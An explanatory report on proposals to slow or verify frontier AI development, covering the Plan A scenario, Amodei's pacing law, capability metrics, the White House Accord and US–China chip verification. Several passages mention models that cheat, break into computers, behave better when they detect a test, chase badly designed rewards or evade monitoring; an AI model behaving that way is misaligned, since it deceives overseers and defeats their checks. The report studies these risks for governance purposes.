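The AI Futures Project wrote a story because it thinks most AI policies fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny. To apply the test, a policy's advocates write a detailed, plausible account of a world in which the policy succeeds. If at any point they cannot explain what happens next without relying on an unlikely event, they have found a weakness. The project compares this to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. It stresses that adopting Plan A is a recommendation, while the effects that follow are predictions.

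The test is good at exposing missing steps. For instance, anyone proposing to slow down after taking the lead in the race has to say what the company in second place does meanwhile. But a complete story can still be very unlikely. In the Plan C story, talks with China fail because Washington will not let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, whereas in Plan A it lets them in. The scenario assumes that American leaders choose wisely, although everyone else is supposed to behave realistically. Writing the story shows what the deal would require of a president but provides little evidence that a president would do it.

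Semafor made a similar complaint, comparing the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many such objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One came from Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan but found it hard to tell its aims from details included for realism. Mowshowitz replied that any story has to choose one path, and every path includes some unlikely events. Greenblatt added that the plan does not have to succeed in full, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot by themselves.

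### Published research and secret projects

Publishing AI research might seem to defeat the purpose of guarding AI, since a secret project could copy every new method, and so could anyone with an open-weight model released before the deal. The proposal acknowledges this problem and favours progress through more compute rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an idea once it is published or leaked.

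Their main defence against secret projects is therefore control of chips, and they estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) separately estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes the rush to superintelligence about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower (6²). A process that took the leaders one year would then take the secret project 36 years, or about 12 at the low end of Larsen's range, which is consistent with the estimate of more than a decade.

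A breakthrough that needed little compute would undermine this calculation. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that such breakthroughs have been rare and that the plan would not obviously make them more common. Theft of model weights is a more serious danger, since the thief would get the finished model without having to train it. Larsen admits that the plan depends on the Consortium eventually agreeing on whether it can prevent such theft. If it could not agree, training would stay paused.

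These measures do little about old open-weight models. A terrorist group could be dangerous without building superintelligence if it improved an existing model enough to help with a pathogen. The Consortium could delay publication of the most dangerous methods, but each exception to publication would make it easier for a company to hide something else.

### If self-improvement stalls

A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked for more discussion of a world in which recursive self-improvement slows or stops. A limit on AI capabilities set above what anyone can build would impose little burden by itself, but countries would still have had to fund inspections and stop training at the start. Companies would also have less reason to invent new methods if they had to share them with competitors.

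Slower growth would also be a problem, because the plan relies on enormous new wealth to make the deal popular, though Mowshowitz believes the plan could survive a much smaller boom. He also says people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A outright. Alexander largely agrees, writing that if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

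Some of the plan would be useful anyway, and that part would not require data centres in Mongolia. Competition between many companies would still limit the power of any one of them, and publishing training methods would still help expose hidden political bias in a chatbot.

### Would a shutdown be safer?

Plan S stops frontier progress for at least a few years and bans research into better algorithms, much like MIRI's Halt. Existing models stay in use, and people can use them about twice as much because chips that once trained new models now run old ones. The paper expresses sympathy for Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A. Plan S would also be simpler, so well-meaning regulators would have fewer ways to get it wrong.

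They still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would have no stronger systems to study during it, so the next race would begin with less progress on safety. Alexander cites arms control as evidence that agreements don't last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

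But Plan A would also have to last eleven years, and its collapse could be worse. Tom Davidson, another researcher, calls its growing stock of chips "dry tinder", and Plan A depends on destroying the new chips in time. A shutdown that also limited chip production would leave fewer to destroy, although the scenario's Plan S lets chip factories keep expanding slowly. Larsen is interested in a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, which he thinks would reduce the stock of chips and be easier to enforce.

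The choice also depends on how hard alignment is. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. The rules would allow that switch, since the pause has no fixed end. But by 2035 AI would be doing much of the world's work, and governments would face pressure to accept a reassuring answer.

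Some people object to ending with a handover to AI, however well alignment goes. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* called handing over in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that avoiding building superintelligence was the only alternative he knew of that was not at least as doomed. Alexander would let the AI systems wait until 2100 if they needed that long to make superintelligence safe. That would allow more time for alignment, but people would already have given up the ability to change their minds.

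### Whether a deal could come in time

Kokotajlo was asked whether rivals could cooperate so closely, and he compared the plan to the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War. In an extract posted by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as allied staff were when they planned the war. The two countries had been hostile before the alliance and kept spying on each other during it. He also thinks leaders have more reason to limit AI than nuclear weapons, because a country's own AI could turn on it or help its president become a dictator.

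The wartime comparison is only partly encouraging. The two countries joined forces against an enemy that was already attacking, and their alliance broke down soon after they won. The danger from AI is harder to see, and a president who wanted more power might find obedient AI attractive. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested that a government frightened enough to make this deal might take over the AI companies. Plan A would then lose many of the independent developers it relies on to spread power.

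The authors never thought the deal likely. In July they put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, slightly above the range in the October version. They have also become more open to starting with domestic regulation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American work.

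Their latest forecast makes the 2029 date hard to defend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the scenario, the deal comes about a year before AI would have fully automated AI research. To keep that margin under the new forecast, the two governments would have needed to agree in 2026.

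The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues, who published quickly, warn that their work may contain errors. Even so, the slowest of their simple projections gives a date of mid-2028, before the next president takes office.

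Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement. That would require persuading a sceptical President Trump, or getting the companies to stop without him. According to Alexander, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. An agreement made now would therefore have to start with the cruder measures from the scenario's first year, such as declarations of chip sales, inspectors at data centres and a complete stop to new training.

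## What do AI companies mean by "pacing the frontier"?

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Staff and executives at the leading AI companies took up the idea in the second half of 2026. Pacing is a way to gain time, and its supporters can want different long-term outcomes. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, while OpenAI's leaders want limits on how far AI may surpass people.

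### The employees' letter

The phrase comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in late July. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

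An early version of the letter listed 1,171 signatories. The number soon passed 1,300, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a 28 July count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

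The modest request helped attract people with different views. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei asked for a slowdown. Under his plan, companies could keep training models, but they would have to take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

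The first step is to place outside safety assessors, called embedded evaluators, inside every frontier company with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The other steps depend on this one, because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same. There is a precedent in banking, where some regulators place supervisors among a bank's own staff.

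In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. The United States would keep its export controls in the meantime. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to that step immediately.

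Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such commitments, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Altman's response to the September essay fits this account. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access.

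Anthropic has more influence when its models lead the field, but Amodei acknowledges that building leading models speeds up the competition. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence in order to improve their safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous systems. Current models do cheat and break into computers, which gives researchers real faults to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

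This is a judgement, and he gives no estimate of how quickly research reduces the risk. If research reduced it by 10% a year, as in the earlier example from Bostrom's model, two extra years would lower a 20% risk only to about 16%. Halving the risk in two years would require a reduction of about 29% a year.

Some evidence suggests that companies can make models better behaved, but it is hard to interpret. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model scored 3.19 for misalignment in the company's automated tests, while the much larger Fable 5.2 scored a better 2.67. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that models have also become more aware of when someone is testing them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they detect a test.

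Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants limits for a separate reason. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he wrote that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

### Five principles for a law

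On 30 November Amodei called for a law that would cover frontier companies but not smaller ones. Anthropic had already argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should do more.

Three of the five principles build on familiar ideas. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

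The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts that AI will help human researchers, but he wants to prevent a model from building its successor without human involvement. He says current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. Under his proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

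The wait would limit how often one improvement can build on another. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. People would have that time to study each model before it influenced the next. But older models could continue capability research during the wait, so each wait would probably delay progress by less than its full length. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, unless regulators measured them together.

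The fifth principle is pacing. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model above a threshold until its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He has not proposed any values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say how much his law would slow AI down.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build it safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered.

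### How to measure the pace

Regulators could enforce these thresholds only with a reliable measure of capability. Compute is relatively easy to count, but it has become a poor guide. On 4 December Kaplan reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, so these much more capable models needed less than ten times as many. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

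Pachocki proposes perplexity instead. It measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that developers kept out of its training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

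Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit and stay within it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Kaplan replied that such a limit could restrict the wrong models. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, and reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. He compared the pretraining loss (log-perplexity) of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

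| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan adds that companies could manipulate the figure. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, that companies use different data, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

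Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI is speeding up research and have embedded auditors check the results. Anthropic published some such figures in September. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August. Monitors had blocked about one in every 47,000 decisions by AI agents, out of more than a billion. In one week of July, safety work took 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. The figures would be more useful if every company published them using the same definitions. Even then, a low rate of blocked decisions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss bad behavior.

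Benchmarks are imperfect too, because no scale of AI capability has equal units (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). A ten-point gain may be a large advance on one part of a scale and a small one on another, which makes it hard to say exactly how much faster progress has become. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them.

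### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and security. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. He describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

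METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and the delays are small by comparison. Even if all capability work had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have brought as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. In fact, the delay applied only to the pretraining of one model.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. The plan relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal names no starting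 limit, verifier or penalty.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving outsiders access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly challenge these redactions without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

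These terms were hard to secure. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their evaluators, which limits the arrangement's independence. METR accepts no payment for its work but receives free use of the companies' models.

METR's separate study of Anthropic's acceleration shows the value and limits of such access. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR was able to say publicly that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration overall. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

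METR lists a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research tested the company's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. This was useful, but much less than the continuous access Amodei described. Mowshowitz concludes that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, because protecting intellectual property makes such access expensive and annoying to provide.

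### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

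Under the one-page accord, each company would have four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to test the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports.

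Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common auditor or testing method. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a company could follow the accord completely and still double its pace. The accord supports Amodei's first step but does little for the second. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the administration's terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

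### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competing AI companies to slow down could violate US antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce because customers usually lose from such deals. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

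Companies usually take on much less antitrust risk by discussing how to test a model than by agreeing when to release one. OpenAI's proposed limits are closer to an agreement on release timing, because rivals would promise not to build more capable products until they met a shared condition. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly about safety standards, but it is voluntary and cannot change antitrust law.

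Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Congress could write an exemption for safety agreements, or it could impose the same limits on every frontier company so that they wouldn't need an agreement. This gives Amodei a practical reason to call for a law in his November essay.

### Objections from critics of pacing

Mowshowitz supports many of the measures but doubts that they are strong enough. A company could satisfy the law with a risk assessment that gave regulators very little information. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and another that it treats as the real one. The major companies also already test their models before release, so mandatory tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. Amodei would address this by letting regulators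 block a model. That would be a serious power, but they would need a clear standard for using it.

Zuckerberg objects to shared limits. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, he told AI companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Companies have some incentive to be careful, since a dangerous product could lose them customers and bring lawsuits. But a company that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost, while its competitors share the benefit of lower risk. Amodei adds that a single careless company could endanger the public, which is why he wants compulsory rules like those for aviation and medicines. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI had monitoring it did not use, supports his argument.

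Other critics think the leading companies want to protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies addresses part of this concern. A waiting period would also hold back the leaders most and give others a chance to catch up. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would still have to pay for audits and evaluators, so the exemption would not remove the advantage of already being there.

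Anthropic's public share sale in November encouraged a more cynical view, that the company had missed a deadline and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, though Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October and said it was improving protection against theft of its model weights. Its lobbying raises a more specific doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its chief executive writes. Diario TI also mentions an Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden state laws, although Amodei's essay says states should be free to go further in most areas.

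The law Amodei wants would not bind Chinese companies. He puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If each new generation of American models were delayed by 90 days and Chinese companies kept their current pace, that lead would disappear after two to four generations. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could do other research while they waited and Chinese companies learn from American work. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

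Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed the plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance.

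## Could rival states agree on a limit and check that it is kept?

A halt and a slowdown both require a government to hold back while its rival might not. Verification means checking that a company or state is keeping to an agreed limit without relying on its word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI without verification, because slowing down alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

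### Why restraint depends on checking

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to slow down or race. The table ranks the outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking listed first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best. But a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too (2 instead of 1), so they can end up in a race that neither wants. If the rankings are treated as values and *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better only if *p* is above one half. If being left behind is much worse, say −6 instead of 1, *p* must be above 8/9, or about 89%.

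Verification raises *p* and warns a country sooner that the other side is cheating, so it loses less. But verification is not enough if a government would rather win the race than have both sides hold back. For that government the 3s and 4s change places, which makes racing the better choice whatever the other side does. An agreement then also needs penalties large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he sees the choice this way.

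### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

To verify an agreement, states must check that declared computers are following the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they need. A country can use some of them alone, while others require access for inspectors or agreements about hardware.

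Counting chips starts at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, compare eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. They conclude that authorities could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could stop production if tracking failed. They also think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today.

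Factory records help less with chips that companies have already sold, especially if smugglers have moved them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China through 2025, so these shipments are a tiny part of the trade. Chip makers keep sales records and governments license some exports, but no international register records where the chips are.

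Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and check that idle machines stay off. They could also rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the recorded result. If they still had doubts, they could have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this last resort reliable because all the chips are in one place.

Cameras and inspectors are available now, but no agreement gives them access, and looking at a rack of chips does not reveal what program is running on it. Closer checks could expose trade secrets or military work, a trade-off between transparency and security that Harack and colleagues discuss in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Inspectors could rerun part of a developer's work to check it, but the developer might design code and data to pass that test while hiding what the rest of the run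 did. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

### Devices that report what a cluster is doing

Inspectors would learn more from devices in or near the chips. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Security features built into a chip could keep a log of its work for confidential analysis. Some chips already have such features for cybersecurity, but a country might not trust a log from a chip that its rival designed. Older, insecure chips might need replacing.
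- Network taps could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the owner declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest need redesigned hardware.
- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing a site has done. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of it, the owner has to explain the rest.

These devices would allow narrower rules. Amodo, which develops such tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that a data centre might prove it is running a model that has passed certain safety tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data. Permitted work could then continue under inspection. A halt depends less on such devices, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is off much more easily than they can work out what it is doing.

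Most of this equipment is not ready. Scher and Thiergart found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that the vast majority of methods needed years of research and development. Alexander is more hopeful, estimating one or two years for Plan A's monitoring system. The two estimates were made a year apart and may not cover the same devices. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until there has been substantial progress. They recommend running pilot projects and having outside experts try to defeat the devices.

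The devices could also do harm. A tap that leaked model weights would help someone steal the model, and a chip that regulators could switch off remotely would give them great power over its owner. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Power use, satellites and informants

None of these devices can reveal an undeclared data centre, but satellites can help because chips produce heat. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

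A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. MIRI's draft agreement would require inspection of anything above 16 H100s, so states could not enforce that limit by satellite.

Electricity records have a similar problem. Data centres draw power steadily, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. But a hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts, the load of about 100 H100s, would look like millions of ordinary commercial customers. Other states can use existing satellites without a country's permission, but they need its power companies to supply the electricity records. A government could cheat by altering those records or by putting the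 chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power.

People may be the best source on a well-hidden project. Spies, intercepted messages, interviews and whistleblowers can reveal a small site as well as a large one, and governments could set up whistleblower programmes without new technology. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A smaller site has fewer staff who could reveal it, and whistleblowers take a much greater risk in an authoritarian state. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

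### Finding 98.5% of the chips

The AI Futures Project thinks governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The number of chips in the missing 1.5% depends on which total is used. Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million, so 1.5% is about 300,000. Alexander also applies the figure to China's own chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of those would be only about 30,000.

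The larger reading is closer to the AI Futures Project's more detailed estimate. The project thinks that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of world compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of the world total in the scenario's first year, when there is far more compute than today.

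Under either reading, enough chips would remain to train a powerful model. At 40% of their peak speed, 300,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days, and 30,000 could do it in a little over three months. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. A hidden project would still be expected to take more than a decade to reach superintelligence, because that would require many more rounds of research, with vast numbers of experiments and AI researchers running at once.

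Larsen estimates that each tenfold cut in compute makes this process about six times slower, which allows a rough test of the claim. If a hidden project has a share *s* of the compute the leaders would have used, it takes 6^(log₁₀(1/*s*)) times as long. The table applies this formula to several estimates of the hidden stock, counting each chip as one H100 and assuming the leaders would have needed one year. The last column uses 3.5, the low end of Larsen's range, instead of 6.

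| Hidden stock | Share of 20.2 million chips | Years needed | Years at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Futures Project's missing chips: 300,000 | 1.5% | 26 | 10 |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggling: 660,000 | 3.3% | 14 | 6 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's unaccounted chips: about 1 million | 5% | 10 | 5 |
| Epoch AI's upper estimate for smuggling: 1.6 million | 7.9% | 7 | 4 |

At Larsen's central figure, a hidden project would still need about ten years if investigators missed 4.5% of the chips instead of 1.5%. The claim is more sensitive to how much compute matters for research, which nobody has measured under these conditions.

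The starting date matters just as much. If AI had already automated much of the research when the deal began, the leaders might have been only six months from superintelligence, and every figure in the table would halve. The AI Futures Project says secret projects become much more worrying in that case. The formula leaves out help from published research or stolen models.

### More sceptical estimates

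Koopmanschap and Barten give reasons to doubt that investigators could find so many chips. They cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (about 78%) to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI's researchers used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with access to company records should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the remainder to be traceable, but say about a million chips might still be unaccounted for.

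They also think that a state might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult. Their evidence on concealment is thin, and intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than published ones. The state would need several such sites to hold 300,000 chips, and each one would add to the risk of discovery.

Smuggling is a more specific problem for the 98.5% estimate. Many smuggled chips passed through intermediaries, so Nvidia's records may not show who has them now. China could declare the chips it bought legally and keep the smuggled ones as a reserve. The AI Futures Project's range assumes that diversion starts a year before a deal, but the shipments C4ADS found began in 2023. However, these chips were smuggled while the United States was enforcing its rules largely without China's help, and under a deal American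 inspectors could visit Chinese sites.

Cheating also becomes easier over time. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years. A hundred H100s, the number that fits into a container, could finish it in about four and a half months. The resulting model would match one from 2026 and be far from superintelligence, but it might be enough for a terrorist group. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the necessary compute falls, finding hidden sites is likely to be the first part of enforcement to fail. Alexander accepts that agreements which require no trust become impossible once people can train dangerous AI on a university's hardware.

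### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have not agreed to any limit on development or to inspections. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed that the two sides would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for it to remain under human control.

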